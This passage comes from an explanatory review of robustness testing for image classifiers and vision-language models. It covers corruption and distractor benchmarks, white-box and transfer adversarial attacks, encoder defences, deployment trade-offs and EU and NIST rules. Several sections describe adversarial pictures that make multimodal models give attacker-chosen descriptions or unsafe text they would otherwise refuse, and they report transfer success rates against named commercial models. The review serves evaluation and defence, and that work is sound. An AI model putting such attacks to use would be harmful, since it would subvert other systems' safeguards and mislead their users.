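| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
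| Mirror flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Upsampling was the most harmful setting on MMBench for all 11 models and lowered one model's score by 33.9 points. The largest drop from an elastic warp was 28.8 points.

Saxena and colleagues emphasise how poorly the visible damage to an image predicts the loss of accuracy. Glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average at its mildest setting, while darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Another of their tables gives an average loss of 4.0 points from the same darkening for the three Qwen models. That figure can't be right if their count of changed answers is correct, because only about 3.1% of those models' answers went from right to wrong, and accuracy can't fall by more than that. With either figure, mild glass blur reduces accuracy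 more than the darkening does.

They suggest the encoder's use of patches is the cause. Darkening leaves the pattern inside each patch intact, while warping or scrambling changes it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by varying the patch size.

Some of the mismatch may instead come from the chosen strengths. Under glass blur, the Qwen models lost fewer points as severity rose: 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 at the low, mid and high settings. According to the list of settings, only the width of the smoothing changes between levels. If the scrambling stays the same, wider smoothing would partly hide it, and the "high" setting could be the gentlest. The losses under upsampling are puzzling too, because enlarging a picture removes nothing by itself. The list gives the enlargement, up to six times, but not whether the program then cropped the picture. If it did, the models may have lost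 points because the crop removed the object in question.

### Four measures and a worked example

An average over 133 settings can hide a few very bad ones, so Saxena and colleagues report several other measures. Let Δ be the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy under one setting.

- The worst-case drop is the largest Δ among the 133 settings.
- The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which Δ is more than a tenth of clean accuracy.
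- The visual gain (VG) is the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy with no picture at all.
- The relative corruption error (RCE) is the loss as a share of the visual gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{VG}}\times 100\%$$

At 100%, a damaged picture is no more useful to the model than no picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the same name for a different measure, which divides by AlexNet's losses.

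InternVL3.5-4B, for example, answered 86.3% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 41.4% without pictures, so its visual gain was 44.9 points. It lost more than 8.63 points, the threshold for a severe failure for this model, in 13 of the 133 settings (9.8%). Its worst-case drop was 30.5 points, under the strongest upsampling. The relative corruption error for that setting is 30.5/44.9, or 68%, so the model lost about two thirds of the benefit of having a picture. Its mean relative corruption error over all the settings was only 7.7%, an average loss of about 3.5 points.

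The "worst case" here is the largest loss of accuracy from any one setting on a fixed list, with that setting applied to the whole question set. Worst-case accuracy W(S), which takes the most harmful change for each picture separately, would be lower even on this list. Upsampling turned 33.2% of InternVL3.5-4B's answers from right to wrong and about 2.7% from wrong to right, a net loss of 30.5 points. A per-question worst case would exclude those gains, so the share of questions the model gets right under every setting is at most 86.3 − 33.2 = 53.1%, and other settings would probably lower it further. Nobody searched for the most harmful warp or blur for a particular picture, and such a search could find many more failures.

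### Problems with the design

Saxena and colleagues score every altered picture against the original answer, but some of their alterations can change the right answer. A mirror flip swaps left and right, so a person who correctly says that the cup is now on the left would be marked wrong. Colour inversion can likewise change the right answer to a question about the colour of a car. Flips also reverse any writing in the picture, which makes it harder for people as well as models to read. Saxena and colleagues call the losses from the upside-down flip and colour inversion "catastrophic", but some of the answers counted as errors may correctly describe the altered picture.

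The results by question type also suggest that some answers marked wrong are correct for the altered image. On MMBench, questions about an image's style had the largest average loss, 5.3 points, and alterations such as greyscale or heavy pixelation can change the style and therefore the correct answer. Asking a few people to answer the same questions about the altered images would show which errors are real. The results for blur, noise and compression are more reliable, since these rarely change what is in the picture.

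The samples are also small. Mild alterations changed an average of 2.2% of MMMU-Pro answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.5 points. With 532 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a net loss of this size extends about 1.7 points either way. The benchmark classes a loss of up to 1 point as benign and one of 1 to 3 points as mild, so 532 questions are often too few to distinguish the two.

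The MMMU-Pro results may be based on even fewer questions than the 532 stated. Five of the nine clean scores, including 31.5% and 42.0%, are impossible with 532 questions, because no whole number of right answers rounds to them. All nine scores and the published losses fit a total of 324, which suggests that only 324 questions were counted.

Sampling error also weakens a finding about severity. In 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, a model's losses did not rise steadily from low to mid to high severity. Saxena and colleagues argue that this can't be sampling noise, because the program applies the same alteration every time. But the choice of questions is still a source of chance. If an alteration has almost no effect at any severity, its three measured losses will be in the expected order only about one time in six. The glass blur result is much firmer, because all nine models lost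 at least 5.6 points on MMBench at the lowest severity.

Relative corruption error becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1. The strongest elastic warp lowered that model's accuracy by 7.4 points, which gives a relative corruption error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues describe this as a "truly adversarial" corruption. But out of 324 questions, 7.4 points is 24 questions and 7.1 points is 23, so the model answered only one fewer question correctly with the warped picture than with no picture. The same model's mean relative corruption error was −6.8%, which they read as evidence that corruption improved its performance. Multiplying by the visual gain gives an average improvement of half a point, or fewer than two questions.

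A small drop in a model's MMMU-Pro score doesn't establish that the model handles degraded images well. On clean images, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly scored 35.2%, while the "thinking" version, which reasons at length first, scored 50.0%. Under the strongest upsampling, they scored 26.3% and 26.9%. The thinking version lost far more points only because it started with a higher score, and its lead over the direct version fell from 14.8 points to 0.6 as the images lost detail.

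### Misleading but harmless additions

A clear picture can also mislead a model. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Distract-Bench, a set of 506 questions whose pictures contain added information that is true but irrelevant. One question asks which group of kittens matches a description that includes their number and markings. The distraction is a red oval labelled "Five Cats" around a group that does have five cats but the wrong markings.

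Sun and colleagues started with 800 questions, mostly on mathematics, from three existing benchmarks. People designed distractions for 100 of the questions. GPT-5.5 used these distractions as examples to create more, and an image generator added them to the pictures. Human experts then checked every picture and removed any in which the distraction was false, relevant to the question or able to change the answer.

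A red label on white paper changes some pixel values by almost their full range, so it falls outside any norm ball in ordinary use. Corruption benchmarks don't cover it either, because it hides nothing. The test compares models that reason at length with the base models from which developers built them, or with their ordinary counterparts:

| Model | Clean accuracy | With distraction | Loss in points |
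|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| MMR1 (reasoning) | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka (reasoning) | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision (reasoning) | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 (reasoning) | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (reasoning) | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
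| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models lost more accuracy to distractions than the base models they were paired with. To check whether they were worse at handling any altered picture, Sun and colleagues also applied ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the same 506 pictures. Under these corruptions, the reasoning models kept a slightly larger share of their clean accuracy than the base models did, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. With distractions, they kept 5.0 points less, a weakness that a corruption benchmark would have missed.

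The evidence from these six comparisons is limited. Five use the same base model, so if Qwen2.5-VL-7B happened to do well on these pictures, all five gaps would be too large. In the sixth, the losses of 1.2 and 4.0 points differ by only about 14 questions. Model generation may also matter more than reasoning, since the thinking version of the newer Qwen3-VL lost less than the older base model did without any special training.

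Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models' written answers mentioned the distractions. GPT-5 mentioned them in 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its right ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the distractions entered its reasoning and caused errors. That probably happened in some cases. But wrong answers that mentioned the distraction made up 11.3% of all GPT-5's answers, about three times its net accuracy loss of 3.6 points, so it may well have got many of these questions wrong without the distraction. A mention can also be harmless, since Qwen3-VL-8B referred to the distraction in 37.5% of its answers and lost almost no accuracy.

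Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for bright red annotations close to the relevant part of the picture, preferably ones that lead to a specific wrong answer. These distractions differ from typical clutter and would probably mislead some people too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that distractions in real photographs vary much more than theirs.

### Norm-bounded attacks on the picture

A norm bound on the picture works as it does for an image classifier, but what counts as a failure is different. The altered picture might cause a wrong answer, a description chosen by the attacker, or unsafe text that the model would otherwise refuse to write. Worst-case accuracy is suitable for measuring wrong answers, but unsafe text calls for an attack success rate, as in tests of chatbots.

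Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) examined all three in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Most of their experiments are white-box attacks on a version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model to describe pictures and to answer questions about them, using 500 pictures from each of six datasets. They scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100.

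With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA averaged a caption score of 100.3 and answered 54.5% of questions correctly. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the caption score fell to 1.1 and accuracy to zero. When the attacker aimed for a particular false description, the success rate approached 100%, although this test used only 25 pictures with three target descriptions each. Ordinary image classifiers show the same near-total failures inside a norm ball, and LLaVA's language model evidently does little to correct them.

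### Retraining the vision encoder

Malik and colleagues found that the harmful signal enters mainly through the vision encoder, so the encoder is the natural place for a defence. The usual method adversarially trains CLIP's encoder alone, then puts it back into the finished model. FARE, one such encoder, has to keep its vectors close to CLIP's originals so that the rest of the model can still use them. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become.

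They tried encoders without that restriction and trained the join and the language model to work with them. The best came from AdvXL, the large-scale adversarial training behind Wang's ImageNet result, in versions that had learned from web pictures and their captions. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with all attacks at 8/255:

| Vision encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: standard attack | Captions: stronger attack | Questions: clean | Questions: standard attack | Questions: stronger attack |
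|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL, web pictures and captions | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the other parts | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

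The AdvXL encoder scored about three times as high as FARE on captioning under the stronger attack, and it did better on clean images. Removing the restriction can't fully explain this, because the encoder trained only on ImageNet also lacked it and did worse than FARE. That encoder was also smaller, so the table does not separate the effects of size, data and training with captions.

The two attack columns also show that a weak attack can overstate robustness. Both attacks stay within the same norm ball, but the stronger one uses several correct answers for each picture and runs again, at higher numerical precision, on the pictures that withstand the first round. FARE's caption score is 39.0 under the standard attack and 13.0 under the stronger one, and even the lower score is only an upper estimate of its robustness. A study that used only the standard attack would have reported three times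 the score under the stronger attack.

LLaVA reads text less accurately with adversarially trained encoders, a loss that average clean scores don't show. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, it scored 42.9% with the original encoder, 39.0% with the best AdvXL encoder of the same size and 31.0% with FARE. Someone who wants a model to read receipts might reasonably reject FARE, especially if nobody is likely to attack the model.

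Adversarial training of the rest of the model helps only if the encoder is already robust, apparently because the language model can't learn to recover information that a fragile encoder has lost. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the original encoder, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced both scores to zero. With the AdvXL encoder, the same training raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2%.

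Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each picture before the encoder processes it, a defence that takes much less computation. This raised LLaVA's near-zero scores to about the level of the robust models, even when the attack averaged over many noisy versions. But they state that the benefit does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, so it is a much weaker safeguard than a robust encoder. Warning the model in the prompt that someone might have altered the picture made little difference.

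The test for unsafe output paired altered pictures with harmful written requests. The robust models produced substantially less toxic text than the original model at every attack strength, although they had not been trained for this. That result would be expected if the attack works by distorting the encoder's output. A robust encoder protects only the picture, so an attacker can still rely on the wording of the request. The encoder would also pass on a misleading red label as accurately as anything else.

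Robustness figures from different studies are rarely comparable because the studies use different bounds. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also replaces LLaVA's encoder with retrained versions, but reports results at 2/255, a quarter of the bound in the table above. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests vision-language models on difficult natural pictures instead of optimised ones, and also concludes that image encoders need more general defences.

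### Whether attacks transfer to closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main models, so outsiders can't run white-box attacks on them. They can still optimise a picture against open encoders and then show it to a closed model. Several studies from 2026 find that this works to some extent. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (October 2026) report that pictures that look almost unchanged to people can lead commercial models to describe something else, and that their method does this more often than earlier ones.

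How often it works depends heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares the model's response with the attacker's intended content, on a scale where higher means more similar. Under a strict threshold of 0.9, its own attack had these results:

| Closed model | Success rate | Average similarity |
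|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 3.3% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 15.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 4.6% | 0.46 |

A lower threshold would raise these rates considerably. The 88% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses that missed the threshold had an average similarity of at least 0.56, assuming similarity cannot exceed 1. Many of them presumably described part of what the attacker wanted. Longer reasoning did not clearly protect the models, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded slightly more often with it.

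Newer models may be harder to mislead. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an older open model to alter pictures and their captions, then asked other models whether each pair matched. The small versions of GPT-5 withstood these edits better than the small versions of GPT-4.1. But if an edit changed a caption's meaning, "no match" could be the right answer, so some successful attacks may not be model errors.

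A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a closed model is robust. Kang and colleagues found with ImageNet-UA that an attack guided by another network can cause far fewer errors than one that uses the model's own gradients. Only a closed model's developer, or a tester with access to its weights, could measure that gap. These transfer studies count wrong descriptions or judgements of a picture as successes, so their success rates don't measure how often a transferred picture would make a closed model produce unsafe text.

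## What each result supports in a decision to deploy

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know how much harm its errors will cause. Neither kind of test measures this directly.

An average-case score estimates a failure rate only if the tested mix of changes resembles the mix in deployment. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones. On a benchmark with half foggy images, it scores 79.5%. In a town where fog affects 2% of images, its accuracy would be 98.2%, and on a coast where fog affects 30%, it would be 87.3%. A buyer can work out both figures from the separate scores for clear and foggy images, but not from the 79.5% alone.

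A worst-case score, or robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs for which an attack found no failure within the bound. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is an average over the data. With a perfect attack, the share of failures would be the probability that a randomly drawn input lies within ε of an error. If robust accuracy is 70%, an attack can make the model fail on at least 30% of images, but its failure rate in use depends on whether anyone attacks it. The same model might fail on 5% of images when nobody attacks it, and on every image submitted by an attacker who can choose which images to alter.

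### What a test without failures establishes

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 trials and no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise this limit to about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that processes a million images a day could make 1,000 errors daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

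The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 images are video frames from 30 drives. Frames from one drive share weather, camera and streets, so the model may succeed on all of them or fail on all of them. In the extreme case there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate can be at most k times as high. For example, if snowy images made up 1% of the test but make up 20% of deployment, k is 20 and the limit rises from 0.1% to 2%. The result sets no limit on the failure rate for a condition that never appeared in the test.

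The same calculation works for attacks, but the result applies only to the attack tested. If an attack fails on all of 3,000 randomly chosen images, it would succeed on less than about 0.1% of similar images, though a better attack might still succeed on most of them.

### Choosing between two models

CARD-Deck and the large adversarially trained network in Li and colleagues' comparison illustrate the choice. On shifted images, CARD-Deck scored 83.54% without an attack and 0.50% under attack, while the adversarially trained network scored 76.04% without an attack and 44.49% under attack.

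Let q be the share of images that someone attacks. The mean accuracies, in per cent, are

$$A_{\text{CARD}}=83.54(1-q)+0.50q,\qquad A_{\text{adv}}=76.04(1-q)+44.49q$$

CARD-Deck leads the adversarially trained network by 7.50 points on unattacked images and trails it by 43.99 points on attacked ones. Their mean accuracies are equal when q, the share of images that are attacked, is 7.50/(7.50 + 43.99), or about 14.6%. CARD-Deck makes fewer errors below that share, and the adversarially trained network makes fewer above it.

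This calculation assumes that attackers pick images at random and attack them as effectively as the test did. The threshold would be higher if attackers were less capable, or if someone found a better attack on the adversarially trained network. If that attack reduced the network's accuracy to 40%, the threshold would be 16.0%.

It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked image costs r times as much as an error on an unattacked one, the expected costs are equal when

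$$q=\frac{7.50}{7.50+43.99\,r}$$

| Cost of an error on an attacked image | Share of attacked images at which the choice changes |
|---|---|
| One tenth of an ordinary error | 63.0% |
| The same | 14.6% |
| 10 times as much | 1.7% |
| 100 times as much | 0.17% |

The choice can also depend on which images the attacker picks. Suppose that an error costs 100 units on 100 of 10,000 images and 1 unit on each of the others, and that both networks are equally accurate on cheap and costly images. An attacker alters 100 images, or 1% of the total:

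| Images attacked | Expected cost, CARD-Deck | Expected cost, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 3,441 | 4,831 |
| The 100 costliest | 11,580 | 7,923 |

CARD-Deck is the better choice against random attacks but the worse one against targeted attacks, even though the share of attacked images is the same. A developer who knows only how common attacks are can't reliably decide whether to use it.

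An attacker who needs only one error, on any image, would defeat both networks. The adversarially trained network fails on 55.51% of attacked images, so such an attacker would need fewer than two images on average. Its higher robust accuracy helps very little in that case, and a developer might do better to use CARD-Deck with some protection outside the model, such as a human check.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), recommends comparing models on a chart with accuracy on one axis and adversarial robustness on the other. A deployer can rule out a model that is worse than another on both. Neither of these two models is worse than the other on both, so the choice depends on the use.

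### Tests for three deployments

A road-sign detector, a medical image classifier and an upload filter need different tests because they face different changes and different attackers. Each row of the table describes one suitable test:

| Deployment | Changes to test | How to pick them | Score to report | Failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign detector | Weather, darkness, dirt, tilted or partly hidden signs | Random sample of signs on the intended routes | Share of signs missed in each condition | Missing signs and deliberate attacks |
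| Road-sign detector | Stickers and paint | Search for patterns that work throughout a car's approach | Share of signs for which a pattern causes an error | Signs that someone covers or knocks over |
| Medical image classifier | New hospitals, scanners and patients | Consecutive patients at hospitals absent from training | Missed disease and false alarms at each hospital | Later equipment changes and very rare diseases |
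| Medical image classifier | Small pixel changes, if outsiders can alter files | White-box search inside a norm bound | Robust accuracy, with the bound and attack | One patient's scan replaced with another's |
| Upload filter | Edits that ordinary users make | Random sample of recent uploads | Banned copies caught and lawful uploads blocked | Edits designed to evade the filter |
| Upload filter | Any edit that keeps the content usable | Search by people and programs, with a fixed number of attempts | Share of banned items that get through at least once | Edits that the testers did not try |

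### A road-sign detector

A car's camera captures the same sign in many frames as the car approaches. Missing the sign in one frame may not matter, but missing it in all of them could cause a crash. The tester should therefore count each sign, instead of each frame, as one trial, which also makes the trials closer to independent.

A random sample of signs would still leave out some ordinary hazards. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. They also cite a study in which moving one object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss or misclassify other objects. A tester could add such scenes but should report their results separately, because nobody knows how common the scenes are.

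For deliberate attacks, the tester should search over stickers and paint instead of pixel values. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that placed black and white stickers on road signs to mislead a classifier. Another attack, ShapeShifter, targets object detectors, which are harder to fool than classifiers because they examine many regions of the picture at different scales. The pattern also has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change. A test that optimised the stickers for a single photograph could exaggerate the danger, because the patterns it finds may fail as soon as the car moves.

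There is little evidence from actual driving. Vassilev and colleagues mention cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, but their review of real-world evasion attacks focuses on face recognition, phishing pages and malware, and includes no attack on a road sign. Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, reproduce an ordinary photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over.

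For most cars, a stop-sign classifier that better resists tiny changes doesn't seem desirable if it makes more errors on unaltered signs, because the car could make an ordinary error at every sign it passes, while attacks are presumably rare. The developer also needs to test the whole car at junctions with missing signs and report how often it fails to slow down.

### A medical image classifier

For a medical classifier, the main concern is a change of hospital or equipment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses a new X-ray machine as an example. On Camelyon17's tissue images, some otherwise accurate models did no better than guessing when the images came from a new hospital. Synthetic blur and noise can help a developer find weaknesses early, but they can't replace images from the hospital that will use the model.

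Overall accuracy is a poor score to report for a tumour classifier. If one patient in 100 has a tumour, a classifier that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate. The developer should report the share of tumours missed and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. Both should be counted by patient instead of by image patch, because patches from one patient are not independent.

When a disease is rare, a test sample also contains few cases of it. Among 3,000 consecutive patients, about 30 would have a tumour. Even if the classifier finds all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Bringing that limit down to 0.1% would require about 3,000 patients with tumours, or 300,000 consecutive patients. A tester can get by with fewer patients by collecting extra tumour cases, provided that they resemble the ones the hospital will see. A collection of large, obvious tumours would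 make the classifier look safer than it is.

Norm-bounded attacks matter only if someone has a motive to alter a scan and access to the file. This might happen if a clinic sends scans to an insurer that pays for treatment based on the classifier's answer. But a person with that access could also submit another patient's scan. A robust classifier would diagnose that scan correctly, but its answer would be wrong for the patient whose scan was replaced. A digital signature added by the scanner would protect against both kinds of fraud, as long as the scanner is secure. If nobody outside the hospital can alter the files, higher robust accuracy would not justify missing more tumours.

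### An upload filter

An upload filter certainly faces attackers. Gilmer and colleagues report that people who illegally stream video crop the picture or film a television screen, and a news story they cite describes pirates who hid films inside 360-degree videos. A norm-bounded test would miss all these methods.

Attackers of other commercial systems also prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent the images it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising pixel changes. This is good evidence that simple edits are common, but weaker evidence that optimised ones are rare, because an image that fooled the detector completely would not have reached the analysts.

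The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The company could count only the attempts it noticed, so the 80,000 figure doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

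To test an upload filter, a developer could give testers a set of banned videos and let them edit each one in any way that keeps it watchable. The testers should have about as many attempts as a real user could make. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the site suspends an account after five rejected uploads, an attacker would need about 200 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. The testers' success rate therefore depends on the site's rules as well as the filter, and the developer should publish the rules along with the rate.

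The right measure of success also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone streaming a boxing match must get that particular match past the filter, so the share of banned items that get through is a reasonable score. Someone who wants to post an offensive picture, and doesn't care which one, can keep switching pictures, so the number of attempts before the first success is more informative.

A developer comparing two models for the filter can easily use the wrong attacked share. If one upload in 10,000 comes from someone trying to evade the filter, attackers account for 0.01% of all uploads, far below the 14.6% threshold for the two CIFAR-10 networks. But those uploads might be more than half of the banned material the filter exists to catch. The developer should therefore compare the models separately on banned and lawful uploads, then weigh missed material against wrongly blocked users.

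Even a good result will go out of date as people invent new edits. The developer can collect the edits that get past the filter, add them to the training data and repeat the test with edits held back from training. Gilmer and colleagues note that developers of malware detectors often assume a motivated attacker can fool their detectors, and use them mainly where attackers have little to gain. An upload filter may likewise be useful if it stops most casual copying and people review the material that could do the most harm.

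### The EU AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

The EU's AI Act covers accidental and deliberate failures in separate paragraphs of Article 15, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under paragraph 4, they must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including with adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

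Nolte and colleagues connect paragraph 4 with what researchers call non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. On that reading, a test on a new hospital's images is evidence under paragraph 4, and an attack test is evidence under paragraph 5. Nolte and colleagues also note that paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" without paragraph 4's qualifier "as possible". The difference may be smaller than it looks, because paragraph 5 also requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

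Article 15 requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no minimum score and names no benchmark, norm or value of ε. Its requirements apply to the whole system, and paragraph 4 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A model's score on CIFAR-10-C or RobustBench could therefore be only a small part of the evidence that a system complies.

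These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, sets two dates for Article 15:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I. A medical image classifier regulated as a medical device would normally belong here.

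According to the regulation, the Act was changed partly because technical standards were prepared late. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these may make the required evidence more specific.

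NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, and it covers deliberate attacks but not failures that happen without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. In it, Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy (average-case performance) and robustness (worst-case performance). The March 2025 edition is current, and its publication page lists only minor corrections since then.

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues set no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application, and they deliberately leave open how organisations should decide whether to deploy a system. They do advise developers to try to break their own defences. Testing before deployment can't prove that a model is secure, but they consider it worthwhile because closing off known attacks can make the remaining ones too difficult or expensive for many attackers. They add that high-stakes uses may need safeguards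 beyond adversarial testing.
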